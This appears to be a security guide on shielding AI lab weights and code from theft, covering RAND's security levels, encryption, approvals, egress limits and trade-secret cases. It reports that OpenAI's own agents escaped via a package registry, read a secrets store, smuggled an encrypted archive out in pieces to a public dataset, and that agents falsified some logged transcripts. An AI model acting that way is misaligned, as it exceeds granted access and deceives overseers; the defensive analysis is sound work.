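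3. **Review merged changes and builds.** The review starts from the earliest possible date of access. It has to cover unmerged proposals that ran in CI, and it should compare the programs now running with fresh builds from trusted code. The same review should include training data, graders and safeguards. If the intruder controlled the machines themselves, reading the code isn't enough, and OpenAI began rebuilding its compromised cluster along with the database and storage.

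4. **Check weight-access logs.** Investigators look for reads by unexpected accounts, from unexpected machines or at times when no job was due. A serving program reads weights as part of its normal work, so a theft through its account could look routine in the store's log. Network records of where the data went next are then more useful. Investigators should also check whether the intruder could alter the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, on a small scale, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

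5. **State what remains unknown.** As with OpenAI's statement after the TanStack attack, a finding of "no evidence" is only as strong as the search behind it, so the company should say which logs it checked and what period they cover. OpenAI was precise about the swapped container image: it confirmed that the swap worked and found no sign that another machine had run the image. A similar statement about source code and weights would have answered the main question that its report leaves open.

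## How to separate access to weights from engineering access

Most engineers at an AI lab need to read and change code, but few need a copy of the weights. If the lab keeps the two kinds of access apart, someone who takes over an engineer's account gets the code but not the weights. Labs combine several controls to do this because no single one is enough, and they start with a list of every copy of the weights.

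### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts controls for protecting weights into five security levels, graded by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the controls in the levels below it. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
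|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs; encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; keys in a separate management system; tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use of the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
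| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; limits on output built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking the access controls, and going around them. The other five are eavesdropping, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, bribing or coercing people, and attacks specific to AI. Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. Eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a lab that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

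The levels are based on expert judgment rather than test results. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

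RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same five-step scale to algorithmic secrets, again going up to the most capable states. It lists 44 ways to steal such secrets.

### Find the copies and reduce them

An inventory lists each copy of the weights, with its location, its owner and the accounts that can read it. It should cover checkpoints on the training cluster, converted and compressed versions, backups, and copies on serving machines and at cloud companies. A thief who finds a forgotten copy can bypass the protections on the main store.

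Keeping a list of copies takes researchers little time, but the list quickly goes out of date if a training run saves a new checkpoint every hour. When OpenAI locked down one model family after the Hugging Face attack, it overlooked a checkpoint with little traffic and shut it down only on July 29, six days after the rest. If a company can miss a copy during an emergency search for a single family, a routine inventory that relies on staff to report copies will probably miss more. Storage and serving systems can record copies automatically, and a search for very large files can find some of the copies made outside those systems.

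The lab then deletes the copies it doesn't need and moves the rest to a few stores it can watch closely. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. With the deletions, researchers lose old checkpoints, which they may want for comparisons or to restart a run that has gone wrong. A lab can't centralize everything, because each group of serving GPUs needs the weights in its own memory. Centralizing also makes the remaining stores more attractive targets.

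### Encrypt the weights and keep the keys elsewhere

Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk or a backup, or who gets into the weight store without the key. If a separate system holds the keys and releases them only to approved programs, a thief has to break into both systems.

These keys have to be stored apart from the lab's other secrets, because a lab that keeps them in a general secrets service, like the one OpenAI's agents read in July, could lose them along with everything else stored there.

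Encrypted weights have to be decrypted before a GPU can use them, so an attacker who controls the machine may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that protects data while a program is using it. In the usual design, the key system releases the decryption key only after the machine proves it is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

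Ordinary encryption adds little work for researchers. Confidential computing presumably makes debugging harder, since engineers can no longer freely inspect a running program's memory. At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup way to recover keys, so if a key were lost, the copy of the model it encrypts could not be recovered.

### Give people and programs only the access they need

An engineer can start an evaluation without permission to read the checkpoint it tests. The engineer submits the job, and a service account with permission to read that one checkpoint runs it. Someone who steals the engineer's password can start evaluations but can't download the model.

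Experts in RAND's report disagreed sharply over how many people should have direct access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. A researcher without standing permission has to wait for someone to grant access, which is most disruptive when a large training run breaks at night.

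Permissions also tend to accumulate. People keep their old access when they change teams, and teams share one powerful account to save time, as OpenAI did with the registry credential it gave its agents. Anyone who administers the permission system can usually give themselves access to the weights. A lab should therefore count administrators among the people with access, along with anyone who can change the programs that read the weights.

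### Let researchers use the model without copying it

Most research depends on the model's behavior and can be done without a copy of the weights. A researcher can send prompts or training examples to a protected server and get back answers, scores or measurements. At SL3, RAND recommends that all authorized users work through such an interface, and that as little code as possible have access to the weights. This eases the dispute over how many people should have access, because hundreds of people can use the model while only a few can copy it.

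An interface also limits the harm when someone misuses access, because a lab can cut off access to a model on its own servers but can't recall a stolen copy. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, access that Anthropic had given to a contractor reportedly let an unauthorized group reach its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The account describes access to the model, not theft of its weights.

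The cost is highest for researchers who study what happens inside a model. For the larger Olmo 3, recording one set of internal values per layer takes

64 layers × 5,120 values × 2 bytes ≈ 655 KB per token

About 100,000 tokens of text therefore produce as much data as the model's 64 GB of weights. An interface that lets researchers export these recordings freely must allow transfers large enough to hide a copy of the weights. The alternative is to run the analysis in the same environment as the weights and export only the results, which requires researchers to send their code in.

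An interface can leak a model without anyone copying the file. An attacker can train another model on the original's answers or, in some cases, infer information about the weights from its outputs. RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on requests per account. A flaw that lets a request run code on the server is a more direct danger, because that code may be able to read the weights.

### Require a second person's approval

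Two-party authorization stops one dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen account, from getting the weights alone. Anthropic uses it as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at that moment. The permission expires automatically.

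Researchers have to find a colleague who is awake and understands the request. If the request is urgent or the colleague has already reviewed many that day, they may approve it without checking. Two employees can also collude, although this is riskier for them than acting alone.

The two-person approval rule covers people, but programs do most of the reading of weights. A serving program that restarts overnight can't wait for two employees, so it needs standing permission, and an attacker who takes over that program can avoid the approval step. Emergency exceptions can create the same gap. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do.

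### Run only reviewed and signed code beside the weights

Code that runs on the machines holding the weights may be able to read them. The lab can therefore require a second engineer to review each change, have its build system sign the finished program, and set those machines to reject any program without a valid signature. An attacker with one engineer's account can still propose a change but can't run it on those machines.

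Anthropic's report says its "code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure" have extra reviews for some changes, mandatory signed commits and named teams that own critical parts of the code. Read literally, the phrase means that some of Anthropic's repositories contain weights, though it may refer to code that handles them.

Review slows research, which depends on trying many changes that nobody intends to keep. A lab can reduce the delay by letting researchers test new code freely on small or public models and requiring review only before the code runs on systems that hold valuable weights. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves engineers' time but makes the review depend partly on a model's judgment.

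A signature proves that someone with the right key approved the code, not that the code is harmless. The reviewers may have missed a flaw, and an outside library may contain one they never looked for. Attackers who steal the signing key can also sign their own code.

### Limit how fast data can leave

Egress limits exploit the size of the weights. The time needed to send a file through a capped connection is

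seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ limit in bits per second

At 100 megabits per second, the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model take about 44 hours to transfer, and the 5 GB that a seller offered from Mistral's repositories takes under 7 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, the weights take about 185 days and the repository data takes about 11 hours.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
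|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 16-bit | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days |
| The same model, 4-bit | 500 GB | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 32 billion parameters, 16-bit | 64 GB | 85 minutes | 6 days |
| The same model, 4-bit | 16 GB | 21 minutes | 36 hours |
| Mistral's repositories | 5 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| Claude Code's source | 20 MB | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |

The limit slows every transfer by the same factor, but only the theft of a large model takes long enough to give the lab a good chance of noticing. Even at 1 Mbit/s, a thief could copy all of Mistral's 450 repositories overnight, and could copy a settings file containing a valuable training technique almost instantly.

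A thief with enough computing power inside the network can convert the weights to 4-bit numbers, which cuts the transfer time to a quarter and leaves a model that usually works nearly as well. Smaller models are much harder to protect this way, and a 21 MB adapter can be copied out as quickly as source code. The cap also has to apply to all routes combined, because ten connections at 1 Mbit/s each would cut the 185 days to less than 19.

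Slowing the theft of weights helps only if someone notices before the copy is complete. OpenAI's agents misused its package registry from May 12 to July 20, except for a few days in early July. In that time, a thief with an unnoticed 1 Mbit/s connection could have sent more than 700 GB, enough for a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model but not a 16-bit copy.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. How disruptive a limit is depends largely on what the connection normally carries. At about 4 bytes per token, 1 Mbit/s is enough for some 31,000 tokens of text per second, so a group of serving machines could work under a very low cap. But a resumable 14 TB checkpoint would take 13 days to reach another data center at 100 Mbit/s. The lab would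 need a faster route for such transfers, with its own approvals, and a thief would then try to use that route.

A large service also gives a thief more traffic to hide in. If a company sends out a million tokens per second, its answers take up about 32 Mbit/s. A thief who added 10% to that traffic could take 2 TB in 58 days. A lab can make this harder by capping outgoing data separately for each group of machines and checking whether it matches the answers the model produced.

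Labs can also restrict where data goes with a default-deny rule, which blocks every destination the lab hasn't approved. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports that, in its author's analysis of 70 breaches, this rule, hardware-based login and a ban on running unapproved programs could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them. That figure is one person's judgment after the fact, and it doesn't separate the effect of the default-deny rule from that of the other two measures.

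Attackers can also send stolen data to approved destinations. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A filter that looked for suspicious addresses or recognizable content would probably have allowed the uploads.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, but it hasn't published the rates. In May 2025 it called these egress controls preliminary and said it expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed even after breaking into much of the company's network. It also said the work had required it to understand how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

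### Log every access and test the controls

Logs should record which account read which checkpoint, which machine it used, how much it read and where the data went next. Because the earlier controls limit access to a few accounts, an unusual read stands out in these logs. A lab can also plant a fake checkpoint that no legitimate job would open, and set an alarm to go off if anyone reads it.

Testing shows whether the other controls work. At SL4, RAND expects a lab's own team to try to steal the weights, by hand and with automated tools. These tests need to cover the whole path to the weights, because storage that blocks outsiders may still accept requests from a forgotten evaluation machine. They also take up engineers' time and can interrupt research.

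An alarm doesn't stop anything if the people who receive it decide to wait, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Under the company's new procedure for monitoring models' reasoning, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Researchers will lose some work to false alarms, but staff are no longer supposed to continue an activity because they are unsure about an alert.

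### What labs say they do

OpenAI's hardening plan of August 2026, a response to its agents' escape through the package registry, bans both direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work. It allows outgoing connections only to approved destinations and puts independent firewalls around the research clusters, designed so that a compromised program can't change its own network limits. High-risk code must run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI also describes systems that look for stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.

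In its own account, OpenAI lists the measures as "changes made" but describes several as still in progress, including the network restrictions and the automated security tests. Some research programs can still fetch live internet pages through a controlled service, with case-by-case approval. CrowdStrike helped validate the findings about the attack, which is different from an outside test of the finished controls. The plan is meant to contain AI agents, and it doesn't specify how many employees can read the weights or how fast data may leave.

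Anthropic's description of ASL-3 has more detail about weights. The company reported that it had more than 100 new security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic also holds general security certifications that require audits, but the description doesn't include an outside test of whether someone could steal the weights.

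ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. In a policy update on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the two standards aren't equivalent despite the shared number.

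Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the new policy still commits the company, whatever competitors do, to at least ASL-3 protections, including the security controls, for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, also provides for outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers since April.

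The public will still see only part of the evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, omits some passages, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the omissions make reviewers with full access more important.

### Copies that other organizations hold

Two well-known leaks began with people who had permission to hold the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version. RAND cites both leaks and counts at least one, and arguably two, cases in which one of the most capable models of its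 time leaked irreversibly.

Egress limits and two-party approval wouldn't have prevented the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights, because both companies had approved sending the weights to outside recipients. They could have kept the weights on their own servers and offered access through an interface, but that would have prevented some research and wouldn't have met the needs of some customers who wanted their own copy. A hidden mark in each recipient's copy can help identify who leaked it, but it can't undo the leak.

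Cloud companies are the most important recipients today, since labs run their models in other firms' data centers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them. Anthropic promises protection against corporate spies under its ASL-3 standard, but he thought executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give spies physical access to the machines. He put the chance of an attempt within a year at about 6%.

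Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment the company uses. Another Anthropic employee said the scenario was outside the policy because people with this kind of access count as insiders. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, but Habryka pointed out that the policy refers to access to the systems that process the weights. They didn't settle the question, though the employee promised to push for clearer wording.

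A lab can reduce its dependence on a host by keeping the encryption keys itself and releasing them only to hardware that protects the weights while they are in use. It still has to trust the hardware's maker, and it should count the host's administrators among the people who could reach the model.

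## How to limit access to the code itself

Code is harder to guard than weights because the people who build a model have to read and change its code every day. A lab can keep weights on a few servers, but engineers normally work on their own copies of the code, so it ends up on laptops, on the machines that test changes and in the containers where coding agents run. Code is also so small that limits on outbound data hardly slow its theft.

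The ideas in the code are even smaller than the code itself. DeepSeek's two fixes for 8-bit training, for example, would fit in a text message, and an engineer at another lab would know how to use them. DeepSeek published them, but a closed lab's secrets can be just as short. File controls can't stop people from remembering what they have read, so a lab has to limit how many people learn each secret.

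### Four ways to divide the code

A lab can keep its code in one monorepo that most staff can read, restrict some directories, move sensitive research into separate repositories, or disclose each sensitive project only to the people working on it. Many labs probably combine these approaches.

| Arrangement | What one engineer's account can read | Cost to staff | How secrets can still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
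| Open monorepo | Nearly all the code and its history | Very little | Through any employee's account or coding agent |
| Restricted directories | Everything outside those directories | Waiting for access; more complicated tools | Through open code that uses the restricted parts |
| Separate repositories for sensitive research | Shared code and the engineer's own projects | Duplicate tools; changes that span several repositories | When research moves into shared code |
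| Project-by-project disclosure | Projects the engineer has joined | Fewer reviewers; teams repeat each other's work | In conversation, or when people change teams |

Git has no built-in way to hide a directory from someone who can clone the whole repository. GitHub can require a particular team to approve changes to a directory, but everyone with access to the repository can still read it. To limit who can read sensitive code, a lab that uses Git has to move that code to a separate repository or switch to a system that checks permissions file by file.

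The main argument for an open monorepo is speed. An engineer who needs a faster way to load training data can find another team's program, see how it works and use it the same day. Someone who changes a shared function can repair every program that depends on it in one step. Wide access also brings in more reviewers. An engineer from another team with access to the code might have caught the random-seed bug in Hugging Face's SmolLM3 before the run had to restart.

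Part of the reason is cultural. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep their research fairly open internally to attract staff and encourage new ideas. The article also quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

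The case for restriction is partly arithmetic. If n accounts can read a secret and each has a probability p of falling into the wrong hands in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, an invented figure, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 86% for 2,000 accounts and 5% for 50. Real accounts aren't independent, since one flaw can expose many at once, and an attacker who learns which 50 people have access will concentrate on them. But the difference is large enough to remain even if the inputs are quite inaccurate.

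Data mixtures, graders, training settings and records of failed experiments are better candidates for restricted access than the codebase as a whole. They are a small part of the code, so most engineers could work without them. Restricting everything would disrupt the most work and add little protection, because much of a lab's code is ordinary tooling.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

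### The warnings at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily.

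Their main example was the monorepo, which let anyone with access to OpenAI's code see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to that person's work. The five people also said the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, even though employees often modified those tools.

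OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. Before this statement, the evidence about what the monorepo contained came from unnamed people and calculations based on file sizes. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring the public, but many of its employees could check the statement, so lying outright would be risky.

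The reply narrows the employees' claim but doesn't contradict it. It refers to "much" of the most sensitive work, so some may have stayed in the monorepo. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said the monorepo held algorithmic secrets, and that could also be true if OpenAI uses "critical details" in a narrower sense.

One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Greg Brockman gave the same fraction publicly in September, so this claim has better support than most of the account. The fraction doesn't show how many of those engineers worked on access to code.

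*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), describes a similar pattern. Independent researchers told the newspaper that they had found flaws that would have let them see OpenAI's internal code, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. In early November OpenAI announced another internal security drive and raised its rewards for such reports to as much as $172,000 (Mediafax, *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*), about 26 times what it paid Hacktron.

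### Can "information tenting" fit this account?

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting", which limits knowledge of a sensitive project to staff the company has admitted to it. During the development of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, only those staff could discuss the project in shared office space. This seems hard to reconcile with a monorepo where anyone could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their work.

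The two accounts can both be true if OpenAI put a few projects in tents and left most of the others in the monorepo. The separate repositories that OpenAI described to Reuters could hold the tented projects' code. Some of the employees' complaints may also predate the tents, since the warnings go back to 2022.

A rule against discussing a secret project doesn't necessarily hide its code. The project usually needs changes to shared training software, and a colleague who isn't on the project may be able to infer what it is from those changes or their titles. To keep such a project secret, OpenAI would have had to restrict all of the files, change history, documents and chat channels.

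The most likely explanation is that OpenAI protected selected projects while keeping broad access as its general rule. This is consistent with Hacktron's access in July 2026, a year after the tenting report, when a connected employee account was still enough to reach the monorepo. A dated list of who could read each tented project's code would show how well tenting worked.

### Losses that began outside the code repository

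In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker took details about the design of the company's AI technology but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Reuters adds that the details concerned GPT-4, and that OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide Slack channels.

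ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the breach was not thought to have exposed training data, algorithms, results or customer data. The breach could still have been harmful, because a discussion can explain how a design works without including the code, and can also explain why the team chose it, which the code may not.

OpenAI executives told the staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they did not tell the police, because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI later said it had fixed the underlying problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner had written an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after the intrusion. He later said OpenAI had fired him after he raised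 security concerns with the board, which the company denied.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In late October 2026, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had gained access to Anthropic Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records, which neither confirms nor rules out Cathedral's claim about model details. OpenAI has since hired Cathedral to help test its defenses.

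Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to confidential information about the computers Google uses to train AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. The reported material covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but it did not include model weights.

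Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in a later indictment. Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan while still working at Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge set aside the espionage verdicts in August and kept the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing.

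**Xuechen Li at xAI.** The evidence about Li comes largely from his former employer, so it is less settled. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, copied confidential files from his company laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025. He had accepted a job at OpenAI and resigned from xAI three days after the alleged copying. xAI says he renamed and compressed the files, deleted logs, and later admitted this in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present.

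Later accounts of the case refer to an alleged theft of xAI's entire code base. The complaint describes the files only in general terms, as technology related to the company's Grok model. It lists weights among xAI's trade secrets but doesn't allege that Li took any.

The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, September 2, 2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Li's lawyer raised the risk of self-incrimination, and Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported a criminal investigation.

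xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 and again, this time permanently, on June 15. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* says she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

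### Employee accounts and coding agents

A lab can make a stolen account less useful by giving each token narrow permissions. Hacktron reached OpenAI's GitHub because the forum tokens worked outside the forum. A coding agent's token should open only the repositories its task requires, and should be read-only unless the agent has to propose a change. Narrow permissions depend on the lab having divided its code, because a token for a single open monorepo still opens nearly everything.

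Short sessions limit how long a stolen token works, but they do less against a fast intruder, since an agent can clone a repository in minutes and Hacktron needed at most two hours inside employee accounts. Requiring a physical security key each time someone connects an agent to internal code would make a stolen token much less useful. Engineers would find this annoying, particularly for agents that run overnight, so a lab might require it only for sensitive repositories.

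A lab can allow only managed devices, which are computers whose settings the company controls, to open the code. Someone with a stolen password then can't clone it to a computer at home. The rule also has to cover the coding agent's web page, because an intruder can read code in the agent's replies without cloning anything. A managed laptop doesn't stop a dishonest employee unless it also blocks uploads to personal accounts. xAI says it kept employees' devices patched and encrypted, but it alleges that Li uploaded the files from one of them.

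Alerts on bulk reading can catch someone who copies a whole project before leaving, but they would probably have missed Ding. His alleged uploads spanned 346 days, and even 1,000 files over that period would average about three a day, which looks like normal work. A better alert would compare each file with the person's current project and check where the copy goes. Ding's uploads went to a cloud service run by his own employer, so a filter that approved the whole service would have let them through.

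Coding agents make these alerts noisier because they routinely clone repositories. A lab needs to record which person gave the agent its task and what the agent sent back, and then compare both with that person's usual activity. Alerts also need to be fast. On August 11, xAI found the alleged copying in a routine log review, 17 days after it happened and 10 days after Li's last day at work. An immediate alert might have led the company to question him before he left.

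The same access limits should also apply to internal AI assistants. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by Reuters, he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and the trial is set for January 20 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

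An assistant should return only documents that the user can already open. Even then, it can gather in a minute what would take the user days to find by hand, so permissions that once seemed harmless may now be too broad.

### What trade-secret law requires

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law xAI used against Li, protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A technique that a competitor can easily look up in a published paper doesn't qualify, even if it sits in a private repository.

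To show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, xAI listed background checks, security training, disk encryption, a written security policy and confidentiality agreements with every employee. The law doesn't require a company to hide code from its own engineers, but a defendant could argue that a company had guarded a secret poorly if thousands of people could read it without needing to. A lab that keeps a record of its important secrets and who can read each one would be better prepared for that argument. It could also more easily identify exactly what a thief took, which courts increasingly demand.

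Proving that a rival used a secret is harder. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's analysis, explains that under California law the owner has to show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret, because possession alone is not misappropriation. Courts can infer use from visible signs. In one case a rival's software had the same odd bugs as the original, and in another a self-driving car company demonstrated advanced abilities ten weeks after a key employee had left a competitor.

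Those signs may not exist for a language model. If a rival copied a learning-rate schedule or a way of scaling 8-bit numbers, outsiders would see only a better or cheaper model, and every leading lab releases those regularly. The proof would be in the rival's code and training records, which the owner normally can't inspect until a court lets the case proceed. xAI's case against OpenAI ended before reaching that stage.

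The law offers much less protection against a foreign state. US law gives foreign governments immunity from most civil suits. An American court has no practical way to search a foreign intelligence agency's computers, and it can't remove a foreign laboratory's knowledge of a technique. The order against Li could work because he lived in California and had devices to surrender and a job offer to lose.

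Criminal law is limited too. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for ordinary theft of trade secrets. But to convict someone of it, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge in Ding's case found too little evidence that Ding had this intent or knowledge at the time of the thefts, despite his companies in China and his later application to a government-backed talent program.

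The government can also act outside the courts. In October 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions can make business harder for those entities, but they don't recover the files.

### Grading secrets separately from weights

A lab can protect its weights very well and still leave its training methods open to most of its staff, so a single security grade would be misleading. The security forecast published in 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, therefore rates the protection of weights and algorithmic secrets separately. RAND also covers the two in separate reports.

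A grade for how well a lab protects its secrets is harder to test than a grade for how well it protects its weights. A security team can try to copy a set of weights and report whether it succeeded, but secrets leak in pieces, and someone who learns ten of a lab's hundred best techniques has partly succeeded. The grade also has to cover chat, documents and meetings, not only code. If a lab tightly restricts its repositories but its staff discuss a secret in company-wide research channels, the lab would deserve a low grade for that secret.

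Grading each important secret would make more sense than grading the lab as a whole. For each secret, the lab could use its own records to count the people and agents able to read it, list the places where staff discuss it, and test whether an ordinary employee's account can find it. Those records would not show what former employees remember or whom they have told.
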